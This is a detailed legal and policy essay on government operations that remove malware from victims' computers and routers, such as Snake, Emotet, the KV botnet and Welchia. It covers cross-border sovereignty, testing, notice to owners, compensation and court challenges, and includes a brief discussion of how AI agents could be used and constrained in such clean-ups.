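|---|---|---|
| France | Any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means is a breach | Breach |
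| African Union | No minimum level of harm; unauthorised access is unlawful | Breach |
| Germany | Negligible effects aren't enough on their own | Possibly lawful |
| Canada | Remote acts with negligible effects don't breach sovereignty and aren't law enforcement abroad | Probably lawful |
| Netherlands | Sovereignty is binding, but its exact limits aren't settled | Unclear |
| Israel | Unclear whether police activity across borders is a breach | Unclear |
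| United Kingdom | No specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace | No breach of sovereignty |

France published its position shortly after the gendarmes announced the Retadup operation. Kenny argues that the operation and the position are incompatible, and that France also broke its own rule by helping with the operation against the Emotet botnet. He is right about Retadup, at least on the French wording about "any effects". Under that wording, even a helpful clean-up is a breach, though France could treat it as a trivial one because it says it will judge the gravity of each breach case by case.

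In 2018 the United Kingdom accused Russian military intelligence of cyberattacks "in flagrant violation of international law". Kenny asks which law it meant if, as Britain maintains, there is no rule on sovereignty. He recommends a minimum threshold of harm, as Germany and Canada do.

A damage threshold wouldn't fully resolve when police may act on computers in another country. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide by a group of international lawyers, treats a police operation against a command server in another state as a violation of sovereignty if that state hasn't consented. Under this view, only the local government may enforce the law there, so the operation is a violation even if it causes no damage. Canada rejects this reasoning for remote acts with negligible effects, but an agency relying on Canada's view may find that the state where the computer is located disagrees.

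### What Article 32 allows

Article 32 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, describes two situations in which police in one member state may access data in another without asking its government (Eurojust, 2024). They may read data that is publicly available, wherever it is stored. They may also use a computer in their own territory to access or receive data stored in another member state, if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of someone with legal authority to disclose it.

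A clean-up fits neither situation, because the files on an infected computer aren't public and the owner hasn't consented. Even with the owner's consent, the article would cover only accessing or receiving data. It doesn't mention deleting anything. The Council of Europe, which oversees the convention, describes the consent provision as an exception to the principle of territoriality. Its guidance isn't binding, but it gives police little reason to read the exception broadly.

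Article 32 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime doesn't expressly forbid police from deleting malware on computers abroad. The drafters couldn't agree on rules for the kinds of cross-border access that the article doesn't cover, and they explained that the treaty neither authorises nor precludes them. Police who want to delete malware abroad therefore have to look to the general law of sovereignty or get the other state's consent.

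### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

Watin-Augouard also defended the Retadup operation by arguing that France had helped other states meet their own obligations. A state has a duty, usually called due diligence, not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. If infected computers in Peru were attacking others, Peru might have to do something about them.

Governments disagree about this duty too. In the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), Japan accepts that it binds states in cyberspace, while the United Kingdom says there isn't yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. A government can't knowingly tolerate an infection it doesn't know about, so the natural first step would be to tell it which addresses are infected.

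Even where the duty applies, it doesn't give other states a right of entry. The *Corfu Channel* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949, arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. But the court also held that the Royal Navy violated Albanian sovereignty when it later returned without Albania's consent to sweep the remaining mines and collect them as evidence. Sending warships is more threatening than sending a delete command, but the British were also removing a danger that Albania should have dealt with.

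### Why silence may not cover an AI agent

Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, warn that silence about cross-border operations can gradually make them legally accepted. However, the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react counts as acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. A government that learns from a press release that French police have removed a worm from its citizens' computers has little reason to protest, so its silence may mean only that it didn't mind that particular operation.

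In all three operations, police sent files or commands that performed a known task, so they did not need to search the computers. An AI agent looking for malware would have to search them, and if its model ran in another country, the owner's government could reasonably regard whatever the agent read as data copied out of its territory.

The FBI believed that the hackers behind the PlugX malware had targeted the governments of India, Vietnam and Pakistan, among others. If an American AI agent searched an infected computer in a Pakistani ministry and opened a few documents to check them for malware, Pakistan couldn't tell this apart from spying. It would have little reason to trust an assurance that the agent was only looking for PlugX.

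States and courts appear to treat copying data differently from deleting it. In 2020 French police copied messages from users of the encrypted phone network EncroChat by sending an update to more than 60,000 phones in at least 120 states. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that a member state doing this must notify the member state where the phone's user is. Under EU law, the notified state can then object if it wouldn't allow the interception in a similar case at home.

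Using an agent also makes it harder to argue that the effects are negligible, because tests can't show what the agent will do on every device. Even Germany or Canada might not accept an agency's assurances about the agent.

Using an agent also makes it harder to know which country a computer is in. A company may run one internal network across Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, and the addresses on it may not show which side of the border a computer is on. An agent that entered through a router in Detroit and followed the infection could be deleting files in Canada a minute later. The PlugX server avoided this problem by checking each computer's address before sending a command that affected only that computer.

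Other states may not tolerate an agent that repairs computers on their territory without their consent. The American government would almost certainly object if China sent one to repair infected routers in Ohio and announced afterwards that it had read only what it needed.

### What states could agree beforehand

The PlugX website is a good starting point for an agreement because it let each government limit the clean-up to particular networks. For an AI agent, a government would also need to approve the list of actions the agent may take, what it may read, where the model runs and who may keep the data. The government should receive the agent's logs and be able to stop the operation at any hour. The agreement should also specify who tells the owners and who pays if a device breaks.

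The agent shouldn't determine which country it is in. Separate software could check a device's location before the agent connects, and block the connection if the location is uncertain or the country hasn't agreed. It would also have to stop the agent from moving to other devices on an internal network, where the location check might not work.

A government's consent to a foreign operation on computers in its territory resolves the sovereignty objection, but the operation must still comply with that country's law. If German police couldn't lawfully search a citizen's laptop, a German minister couldn't make the search lawful by inviting the FBI to do it. In the PlugX operation, American authorities properly obtained a warrant for the American computers, even though French police ran the server.

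Asking for consent after an attack has started may be too slow. Wilde and Landi report that formal requests for legal assistance can take months or years, and they want democracies to agree on standard criteria for consent. With such criteria, allies could fairly easily approve a fixed command for a named botnet. They would need much more detail before approving an agent, and that approval should lapse if the developer changes the model.

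Existing treaties don't fill this gap. The Budapest Convention's second protocol, from 2022, covers electronic evidence. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, aims to improve cooperation more generally, but according to ccinfo.nl it takes effect only once forty states have joined.

Many of the most infected countries may refuse to join any agreement on clean-ups. Police can still send those countries' national response teams the addresses of infected devices and offer a tested removal tool. Many of them will accept this help, since more than three times as many governments asked for the PlugX records as took part in the PlugX clean-up.

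## Choosing and testing the technical action

Even with approval from a judge or a foreign government, engineers have to decide what to send to each computer and test beforehand whether it will break anything. Existing malware is a useful starting point, because an agency that learns how to send it commands can act on infected computers and leave clean ones alone.

### Snake: making the malware disable itself

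Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) had used Snake, a spying program, since about 2004. The FBI found it on hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries. Most of these computers only relayed stolen data towards Russia, disguising its destination.

The FBI learned how Snake worked partly from owners who agreed to help. In 2016 it traced the malware to an American organisation, which let the FBI scan its computers and then monitor them. The traffic led the FBI to other victims, and it asked for their consent too. Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* describes seven victims, four of whom agreed to monitoring. One of the other three had closed down and thrown the computer away.

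By May 2023 the FBI had built a tool called PERSEUS and wanted to use it on eight computers in five judicial districts, the minimum number of districts under Rule 41. PERSEUS first sent each computer the opening of an exchange in the Snake malware's protocol. Snake gives a response that no other program gives, while a clean computer treats the message as an ordinary web request or drops the connection. All eight computers gave Snake's response before the FBI applied for the warrant. PERSEUS would then send commands to stop Snake and permanently disable it by overwriting vital parts of it. A computer without Snake would ignore these commands, so it mattered little that the last listed check on three of the computers was two months old.

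Forry promised that this would not affect the owners' legitimate programs or files. The warrant listed only the commands to stop and overwrite Snake, and the FBI didn't ask to copy any documents. But unlike the Exchange warrant, this one didn't expressly ban copying. Snake let its operators run any command, so an agency that could impersonate them could probably have taken files too. The owners' privacy therefore depended on the FBI running only the listed commands.

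The affidavit describes the tests as extensive and says that a treated computer would keep working normally, but it doesn't say how many machines the FBI tested, what systems they ran or whether anyone outside the FBI checked the results. Snake ran in the core of the operating system and examined incoming data before other programs received it, so a faulty command could plausibly have crashed the whole computer.

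The FBI planned to clean all eight computers at once, while foreign governments dealt with infected computers on their own territory. Otherwise the FSB could have watched the first clean-ups through computers still infected and changed Snake to resist the rest. That's a good reason to act on them all at once, but a flaw in the commands could then have reached every computer before anyone noticed the first failure.

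Even with Snake disabled, the FSB could use passwords it had stolen by recording keystrokes to get back into a computer and restore the malware. Only the owners could prevent this, by changing their passwords.

### Emotet: an uninstaller with a date

Emotet spread through spam emails, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, then put its own file where infected computers downloaded Emotet updates.

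The file immediately redirected the malware to police servers and changed its encryption keys, which locked the criminals out. It also contained an uninstaller that wouldn't run until 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, explain that the first public report misread the date as 25 March because the code counts months from zero.

Police controlled Emotet for three months before removing it from infected computers. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the BKA as saying it needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and let their users clean them completely. Hasherezade and Segura likewise thought the delay gave administrators time to investigate and look for other infections. The delay makes sense for Emotet in particular because its operators used it to install other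 malware, such as ransomware, which the police file didn't remove. An owner who found Emotet in February would know to look for something worse, and deleting it at once might have removed the best clue that other malware was there.

The police also needed time to deliver the file, because a computer received it only if it was switched on and contacted the right server. Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, told an American judge that about 2,000 computers in the United States had received it by 19 February, but thousands of others known to have been infected had not. The FBI had already used three warrants and was asking for another two weeks.

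Newman's affidavit explains the new keys and servers but doesn't mention an uninstaller. If American computers received the same file that Malwarebytes analysed, which seems likely, the judge approved a file that would later delete things, and the application didn't say so. The deletion date also fell well after those two weeks ended. An earlier application may have mentioned the deletion, but the papers for a warrant should describe every effect of the file it covers.

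On the scheduled date, the uninstaller removed the entries that made Emotet start, then tried and failed to move its file to another folder. Linda Bertram, a Frankfurt prosecutor, explained in the slides for a talk (2022, in *Gefangen im Netz*) that the criminals' program had stopped running but remained on the computer in quarantine. The BKA had published a detection rule nine days earlier to help with the remaining clean-up. An inactive file is far less dangerous than a running one, but an owner who read that police had "uninstalled" Emotet had little reason to look for the file.

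Critics mostly worried about the law. BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021* asked whether changing the malware on people's computers was computer sabotage under German law. Others argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, even if the result was welcome. AusCERT's *Emotet, now neutralised, may have friends you'll want to clean off your* (2021), from an Australian incident response team, warned of friction between police and the teams that help victims, and noted that owners hadn't consented.

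German prosecutors had relied on what Bertram calls a "hybrid" order, which combined seizure with the use of technical means and covered systems discovered later. A 2026 German government bill, published by the Bundestag, would give the federal police clear powers to read, delete and change data on computers to stop cyberattacks, which suggests that their existing powers are unclear.

### Router changes that an owner can undo

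The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon used a network of infected routers called the KV botnet. Restarting a router removed the malware, but some routers run for a very long time without a restart, and their owners didn't know they had a reason to restart them. A restarted router could also be infected again, and the manufacturers no longer issued patches.

The FBI therefore combined deletion with temporary barriers. According to the KV botnet affidavit, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI would delete the malware, then change settings that the malware used to communicate. A fuller copy, also published by the department, adds that the FBI would block connections used only by the botnet and make any surviving malware communicate with itself. A restart would also undo these changes, so an owner who unplugged the router because the internet was slow would end up with a clean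 router that still had the same vulnerability.

The FBI could have tried a more lasting fix, but it told the judge that it didn't want to install software and preferred "less invasive" steps. It asked for permission to repeat its commands for 14 days, presumably so it could rerun them on any router that a restart had exposed.

The FBI also limited the commands to Cisco and Netgear routers, which made up the overwhelming majority of the botnet, and tested the deletion on every type it had found there. Routers of any other make would stay infected. This was sensible, because the FBI was most likely to break the types of router it hadn't tested. It left any other malware on the routers alone.

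The FBI needed a different approach for Moobot, the botnet that Russian military intelligence used. Criminals had installed it on Ubiquiti routers that still had the default password, and the Russians then added their own files. The FBI deleted files and also changed the firewall to block anyone from managing the router over the internet. The owner could reverse the firewall change from inside the home or office, or with a factory reset.

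A factory reset also restores the router's default password. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* warned that this would leave the router open to reinfection unless the owner then changed the password. It advised owners to do a factory reset, then install new firmware and set a new password. An owner who did only the reset would be less protected than one who ignored the advice.

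The FBI could in principle have set new passwords itself, but then owners wouldn't have known the passwords to their own routers. Blocking remote management was less disruptive. The Justice Department said it didn't affect the routers' normal functionality, but it may have inconvenienced a few people, such as a small business whose technician managed its router from another city.

These measures only delayed the attackers. Edgar expected Volt Typhoon or a similar group to find or build another botnet, and pointed out that the FBI had cleaned only routers in the United States, while the KV botnet was worldwide. The Russian unit behind Moobot kept operating, and the FBI acted against it again two years later in Operation Masquerade.

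### Weighing the options

American agencies have usually deleted malware and left patching to owners. The Exchange operation did not patch the servers. After the Cyclops Blink operation, the U.S. Department of Justice told victims in *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (2022) that they still had to fix the vulnerability. Deletion is easier to test because engineers can study the one program they want to remove. A patch changes software that the owner depends on, and it may fail on a device with an unusual setup.

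Deletion may achieve very little if the attacker can return the next day, which is the argument for patching. For routers, blocking the attacker's way in is usually a better compromise than either deletion or patching, because it closes the security hole for a while without replacing any of the owner's software. The FBI did this with Moobot and again in Operation Masquerade, where iTnews reports that it entered the routers by the same method as the Russians. Patching is easiest to defend when the manufacturer has already released the patch, the agency has tested it on that exact model, and the owner can restore the old version.

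Temporary changes limit the harm from a mistake and leave the owner in control. In practice, though, owners can reverse a change only if they know about it. Suppose the FBI's firewall rule stops a shopkeeper from checking the router from home. Unless someone has told the shopkeeper about the rule, they won't think to undo it and will more likely blame the internet provider. Reversing the change with a factory reset also wipes the owner's other settings, sometimes including the login for the internet connection. An approving official should therefore ask what the owner would lose by reversing the change and how the owner would find out that it can be reversed.

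Permanent changes make more sense for a program like Snake. It had no legitimate purpose, so no owner would want it back, and a temporary measure would have given the FSB another chance to use it.

Acting in stages lets an agency find mistakes while they are still small. The U.S. Department of Justice applied for nine successive warrants in the PlugX operation. The file used against Emotet also reached infected computers gradually, as they came online. The case for acting on every computer at once is strongest for Snake, because its operators were skilled, active and able to watch the operation.

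An agency can run a pilot, a trial on a few real devices, if some owners have agreed to help. The FBI already had cooperative owners in the Snake investigation. Running the commands on one of their computers might have alerted the FSB, but the FBI could have copied that computer's whole system and tested the commands on the copy. The rarer the failure an agency wants to detect, the more devices a pilot needs.

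An agency must also decide whether to copy any data. The November 2017 Kelihos warrant, attached to Peterson's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Search* (2017), allowed the FBI to take only internet addresses and routing information. It banned capturing content or doing anything that would cut a computer off from the internet. In the Emotet operation, the police servers likewise recorded addresses but no content.

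In the Moobot operation, the FBI copied "stolen and malicious data and files" before deleting them. The copy can serve as evidence against the hackers, and it lets a reviewer check that the FBI deleted the right files. But the Russians had used the botnet to collect passwords, so the FBI may also have copied the passwords of people who had never owned one of these routers. The department's assurance that it didn't collect "legitimate user content" doesn't clearly cover those passwords. An agency that only needs to prove what it deleted could keep one sample of the malware and record a digital fingerprint of each file it removes.

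### Welchia: a helpful worm that jammed networks

The best-known failure in this field was a worm called Welchia, or Nachi, which did not come from a government. It appeared in August 2003, about a week after another worm, Blaster, began spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It was designed to delete itself in 2004.

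On a single computer this might have looked like a favour, apart from the unrequested restart. Welchia then used the computer to look for others, sending a short message called a ping to one address after another to see which would reply. This is harmless when one computer does it, but thousands doing it on the same network left little room for other traffic.

Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and clogged the network that the US Navy and Marine Corps shared. In September it forced the State Department to shut down its visa screening system for several hours. The worm was meant to help, but none of these organisations had asked for it, and they had to treat it as another infection.

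Testing the repair on one computer, or even ten, wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the harm came from many computers searching at once. The end date didn't prevent the disruption either, since it began within days. Official clean-ups have avoided this problem by sending commands from computers the agency controls, or by waiting for infected computers to request them. An AI tool that copied itself between devices would cause the same problem again.

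### Has an official clean-up ever broken anything?

There appears to be no published case of an official clean-up breaking a victim's computer or router. Edgar, who criticizes the legal theory behind the warrants, writes that the operations have been valuable and "apparently without negative consequences". The failures on record are milder, such as Emotet's uninstaller leaving a file behind and the FBI probably failing to remove some of the Exchange web shells.

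This record is somewhat reassuring about widespread failures, but much less so about rare ones. If the FBI had disabled half the routers in the KV botnet, hundreds of owners would have lost their internet access within days of each other, and a journalist would probably have noticed.

The reassurances come from the agencies that ran the operations. The Justice Department's statements about Moobot and Masquerade describe testing before the operation, but mention no survey of owners and no count of how many routers were still working a week later. The department credits MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an outside research centre, with helping to test and validate Masquerade. That's better than relying on the FBI alone, but the announcement gives no test results.

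Owners are also badly placed to notice that an operation has damaged their device. Suppose the FBI treats 600 old routers and three stop working. Routers of that age often fail anyway, so the three owners would probably buy new ones without looking for the cause. In the KV case, the FBI also asked for permission to delay notice for up to 60 days. An owner might have thrown the broken router away weeks before the provider's message arrived.

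Some operations also involve very few computers. Even if someone had confirmed that all eight Snake computers kept working, the true failure rate could still have been about 30%. A larger operation would provide better evidence, but only if somebody checked the devices afterwards.

Edgar wants Congress to require a technical audit after each operation, with a report to the court on any mistakes or problems. Until agencies publish something similar, outsiders can reasonably conclude that these clean-ups haven't caused obvious, widespread damage, but they can't tell how often the clean-ups have broken individual devices.

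### An action fixed before it ran

In all four official operations, engineers finished the commands before sending them to victims' computers. Emotet's uninstaller ran three months after its release, but the police had already decided what it would do and when.

The tests were useful because a command that works on one Netgear router will very probably do the same thing on another of the same model with the same firmware. The FBI could leave out any make it hadn't tested. Outsiders could also check the work, as Malwarebytes did when it analyzed the Emotet file weeks before the uninstaller ran.

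Welchia's author also decided in advance what the worm would do to each computer, but had no control over how many computers would run it or on which networks. In the Snake operation, the FBI fixed both the instructions and the list of eight computers, and nothing it sent to them could spread to any others.

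## Telling owners, reviewing the operation and repairing harm

When a clean-up ends, most owners don't know that a government has accessed their computers. They can't check the work, undo it or complain about it until someone tells them.

### What American law requires

American police who search a house must give the occupant a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they took, or leave both at the house. Officers who search a computer remotely can't leave paper documents behind. According to Lerner, the Justice Department argued that remote searches needed their own notice rule, and the 2016 amendment to Rule 41 added one. Under *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure Rule 41*, officers must now make "reasonable efforts" to serve the warrant and receipt on the person whose property they searched or who possessed the information they copied. They may use any means, including email, that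 is reasonably calculated to reach that person.

The rule only requires an attempt to give notice. A government agent who writes to a sensible address has probably complied, even if the message lands in a spam folder. The word "or" in the rule may also leave a gap. Many households rent their router from an internet provider, and notifying the provider might satisfy the rule even if the family never hears about the search.

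EPIC, an American privacy group, had urged the drafters to reject the amendment. It argued that notice and the presence of an officer were key requirements of a Fourth Amendment search, and that the law had limited covert entry.

The Constitution adds little to the rules on telling owners. In *City of West Covina v. Lawrence Perkins* (1999), which concerned a homeowner whose property police had seized, the Supreme Court held that police must take reasonable steps to tell owners they have taken something, but needn't explain in detail how to get it back. A notice can therefore be lawful without mentioning that the owner of a broken router may be able to claim compensation.

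A judge may delay notice if a statute allows it. The usual statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3103a, requires reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice could have a harmful result, such as the destruction of evidence. The delay normally ends within 30 days of the search, but a judge can set a later date if the facts justify it, and can extend the delay.

Some delay in notifying owners is reasonable while the hackers could still react to the operation. Once the Justice Department announces the operation publicly, the hackers know about it, so further delay only keeps details from the owners. A judge could prevent this by ordering that any delay end on the day of the announcement.

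### How owners found out

After the Exchange operation, the FBI emailed victims from an official address if their contact details were public. For the rest, it emailed their internet providers and asked them to pass the message on. It has also relied on providers to notify owners of home routers, including in Operation Masquerade. Rule 41 doesn't require providers to forward these messages, and a busy provider might not do so.

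Owners may not believe the message, as the German trial with hacked websites showed. An email telling owners that the FBI accessed their server last week and deleted a file sounds even more like a scam. The agency can make the message easier to believe by publishing the same text on its own website, with a telephone number.

People who follow such news may see a public announcement, but a particular shopkeeper can't learn from it whether the FBI entered their router. An agency could set up a page where owners can check whether their router's internet address is among those treated. Dutch police did something similar after the Emotet operation, with a page where people could check whether their email address was in data seized from the botnet.

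A notice to owners is easy to write if every device received the same fixed command. If an AI agent took different steps on different routers, each owner's notice would have to be based on the agent's log for that device.

Dutch police tried the most direct way of telling owners in October 2010, after seizing the servers behind the Bredolab botnet. The botnet had included more than three million computers at its height, according to Threatpost's *Bredolab*. The police uploaded their own program to infected computers around the world. The program sent the user's web browser to a police page that warned of the infection and explained how to remove the malware (Dissent, 2010, *Did Dutch Police Break the Law Taking Down a Botnet?*).

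This avoided the hardest part of notifying owners, which is finding their names and addresses. It also let owners decide whether to remove the malware. But the police had to run code on strangers' computers in other countries to deliver the warning. The security company F-Secure said at the time that this was rare because it might count as "unauthorized use", and Dissent thought the police had probably broken computer crime laws. Fake virus warnings were also a common scam in 2010, so a cautious user had good reason to close the page. The method doesn't work on a web camera, which has no screen.

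The Internet Governance Project's *Dutch police inflates Bredolab botnet success by factor of ten* (2010) reported that the Bredolab botnet was back within days.

### Who checks the work

Under Rule 41, the officer must promptly return the warrant to the judge with an inventory of what officers seized. If they copied electronic information, the inventory may describe only the storage media. The rule does not require the FBI to report how many routers failed after an operation, so a judge who wants to know should make that report a condition of the warrant.

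Judges must also report delayed-notice warrants to the federal courts' administrative office, which sends Congress yearly totals. Because these totals count applications, one warrant for 500 routers counts the same as one warrant for a garage.

Unsealed court papers have been more useful. Edgar and Schwarz could criticise the legal theory behind the clean-ups in detail because the Justice Department had published its applications. But the department didn't have to answer them, and the FBI continued to rely on the same theory.

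Official reviewers have found fault with the use of related powers, but their criticism has not always changed practice. The Dutch inspectorate has repeatedly criticized police use of unapproved hacking software, but this has not stopped police from using it. In 2020, Canada's national security review agency found that CSIS had included some people in its threat reduction measures without a rational link between them and the threat. The agency could only recommend that CSIS take more care.

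In 2015, the British Parliament's intelligence committee complained that surveillance law was needlessly complicated and lacked transparency. Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act the following year. In 2023, a specialist British tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had held surveillance data unlawfully for years, but it declined to cancel the surveillance warrants. All these findings concerned surveillance or measures against people, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone would catch a mistake in a botnet clean-up.

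### Who pays for a broken router?

Suppose an FBI command permanently disables an old router at a dental practice, and the practice loses a day's appointments. The dentist can't sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the operation was lawfully authorised. Rule 41 lets people ask for the return of seized property, but here the FBI seized only the malware.

An owner's best route to compensation is probably the Federal Tort Claims Act. It lets people sue the government for a federal employee's negligence if a private person would be liable for the same conduct under state law. The owner must send the agency a claim for a specific sum within two years, and can go to court if the agency refuses it or hasn't decided after six months.

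The main obstacle is an exception for decisions that involve discretion and policy judgement. Government lawyers could argue that choosing how many router models to test is such a decision. The dentist would have a stronger case if a technician had ignored the test plan and sent the command to the wrong model. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived a lawsuit by a family whose house the FBI had raided by mistake, but left a lower court to decide how the exception applied.

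The dentist could also argue that the government took private property for public use and owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment. That claim looks harder to win, because some federal appeals courts have rejected similar claims from homeowners whose houses police wrecked while pursuing a suspect.

Bystanders have a better chance of compensation in Germany and the Netherlands. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that a landlord may be entitled to compensation when police damage a flat during a lawful search aimed at the tenant. The Dutch Supreme Court had accepted a similar claim in 2001, on the principle that one person shouldn't bear an unusual share of the cost of police work. A router owner could make the same argument if a government AI agent damaged the router.

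However, German police law can treat the owner of a dangerous object as responsible for the danger, even if the owner did nothing wrong, and a responsible person generally gets no compensation for lawful police action. An agency could argue that an infected router is a dangerous object.

In Britain, anyone who believes that police or an intelligence agency has unlawfully hacked their device can complain for free to the tribunal that ruled against MI5. The tribunal can award compensation, but it decides whether officials acted lawfully, so the owner of a router that broke during a lawful operation might get nothing.

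In all these countries, the owner must also show that the operation caused the failure, but the agency holds most of the records. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $100 router. An agency could instead offer to replace any treated device that stops working within, say, 60 days, without asking for proof. For 600 routers at $100 each, this would cost at most $60,000. The dentist would still need to claim separately for lost appointments.

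### Playpen: one warrant, thousands of computers

The most serious court challenges to government hacking have come from people the police wanted to prosecute. In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a hidden website for child abuse images, and ran it from its own servers in Virginia until 4 March. Visitors used Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, but an FBI program revealed their addresses.

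Schneier (2016), in *Large-Scale FBI Hacking*, cited a court filing that put the number of addresses at about 1,300. He found it hard to believe that a single warrant could lawfully cover so many computers. Shaikh, in *One Warrant to Rule Them All*, reported a later total of more than 8,000 computers hacked by the FBI in 120 countries.

A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Virginia had signed the warrant. At the time, she could normally authorise searches only in that district, and the application form named it as the place to be searched. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accused the FBI of misleading her, since the FBI knew that visitors could be anywhere. EFF acknowledged that the attached affidavit described the program more fully, but said it still never made clear that visitors could be outside the district.

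Defendants asked courts to exclude the evidence, and some trial judges agreed. The government won every time on appeal, though the courts disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *United States v. Henderson*, the Ninth Circuit held that the warrant was void and that the error was constitutional. In 2019, the Second Circuit only assumed a violation for the sake of argument.

The government won because of the good-faith exception, which the Supreme Court created in *United States v. Leon* (1984). It lets prosecutors use evidence from an invalid warrant if officers reasonably relied on it. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and the Eleventh Circuit reasoned in *United States v. Taylor* (2019) that this purpose doesn't extend to a magistrate judge's mistake. By its own count, it was the eleventh appeals court to rule on the Playpen warrant. The Supreme Court had by then refused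 to hear several of the cases, according to the Fifth Circuit.

One of the three Eleventh Circuit judges, Tjoflat (2019), disagreed in *United States v. Steven Vincent Smith* and would have excluded the evidence because of the conduct of the officials who sought the warrant. That seems right if they knew the stated location was misleading, since the mistake would then have been theirs as well as the issuing judge's.

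In at least one case, *United States v. Michaud*, prosecutors had to either disclose classified information about the hacking program or drop the charges. Gizmodo reported that they dropped the charges but left open the possibility of bringing new ones.

The 2016 amendment to Rule 41, which the Justice Department proposed before Playpen, now lets a judge authorise this kind of search. EFF campaigned against it, partly because the botnet provision would expose innocent victims to FBI searches.

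### EncroChat and the search for a court that would listen

French investigators regarded the whole EncroChat phone network as illegal, and from 1 April 2020 they used malware to collect data from more than 66,000 users, without needing grounds to suspect each one. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, and authorities had seized or frozen almost €900 million (Lannier, 2026, *EncroChat*).

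France classified the method police used to obtain EncroChat messages as a defence secret, so defendants couldn't examine it. The Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy rules in April 2022, partly because the head of the technical service had to certify that any decrypted results were genuine. A year later, France's highest criminal court decided that the certificate wasn't required for the EncroChat messages because police had captured them in readable form and hadn't decrypted anything. The court had looked at papers that the defence couldn't see.

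In January 2025 the same French court held that the operation wasn't mass surveillance, because it was limited to EncroChat's users. Lannier points out that it covered all of them, and that the French courts never fully examined whether the hacking was necessary and proportionate.

Courts in other countries mostly trusted the French. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal allowed prosecutors to use EncroChat messages, according to Computer Weekly. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal decided that the National Crime Agency hadn't needed a different warrant from the one it obtained, Computer Weekly reported. The Dutch Supreme Court also accepted EncroChat evidence, though defence lawyers told Computer Weekly that the court had relied on disputed facts.

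The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a prosecutor doesn't need a judge's approval to request data France already holds, if a prosecutor could order the same transfer within their own country. It also said that courts should exclude evidence that the defendant can't comment on effectively.

In December 2024 a Berlin court went further than most by refusing to use a man's EncroChat messages and acquitting him of most charges. According to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*, the court reasoned that German courts wouldn't have approved the hacking, and that the EU's notification rules protect individual users as well as states. A year later the Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2025) overturned the acquittal. It found that the Berlin judges had been too quick to dismiss confessions, including the man's own, and saw no concrete sign of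 tampering with the messages. In May 2026 the BGH (2026) rejected another challenge on procedural grounds.

In September 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to consider a complaint against France by two people facing prosecution in Britain, saying they should have gone to the French courts first. Lannier doubts that foreign defendants could have known how to bring a case there, or that French courts would have heard them.

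The same problem arose with Sky ECC, another encrypted phone network that French police had intercepted. Courts elsewhere wouldn't review what the French police had done, and foreign defendants couldn't get a French court to do it. An Italian court in Catanzaro therefore excluded the messages, according to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), an account by defence lawyers. In October 2026 Austria's Constitutional Court ruled that evidence from foreign police is usable only if it meets Austrian standards on fundamental rights, according to the defendants' lawyer in APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026).

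The EU's Court of Justice must now decide whether France has to let foreign defendants challenge the interception, a question set out in Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026). Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026) reported on 5 December that Andrea Biondi, the court's adviser on the case, had concluded that France does. The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to. Biondi didn't find that the interception was unlawful, and it isn't clear whether defence lawyers would get the technical details even if France had to hear the challenges.

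More cases are pending before the European Court of Human Rights. One was brought by a man convicted in Bremen (*Silgir v. Germany (No. 2)*, 2025). Another is a Norwegian case about Sky ECC, described by Fair Trials (2026), a group that campaigns for defendants' rights. In the German case, Fair Trials told the court that defendants need the raw data to check the edited version that prosecutors use.

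### Why clean-ups met less resistance

The purpose of clean-ups may have softened criticism of them, because people are more forgiving when police enter a computer to repair it than when they enter to collect evidence. But good intentions didn't prevent criticism. The Dutch police were accused of breaking the law over Bredolab, and civil liberties groups objected to the FBI's mapping of botnets even though its aim was to warn victims.

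Secrecy explains some of the anger about EncroChat, whereas the FBI published the command it used on the Exchange servers. But secrecy can also prevent criticism, since hardly anyone could object to Canada's 2024 router warrant until the court released its reasons two years later.

The longest series of American rulings on government hacking came from cases against visitors to a child abuse site. These defendants attract little sympathy, but they faced prison, had lawyers and could ask a judge to exclude the evidence. The owner of a router that the government has cleaned of malware has usually lost nothing they know of, and American courts generally require a concrete injury before they will hear a case.

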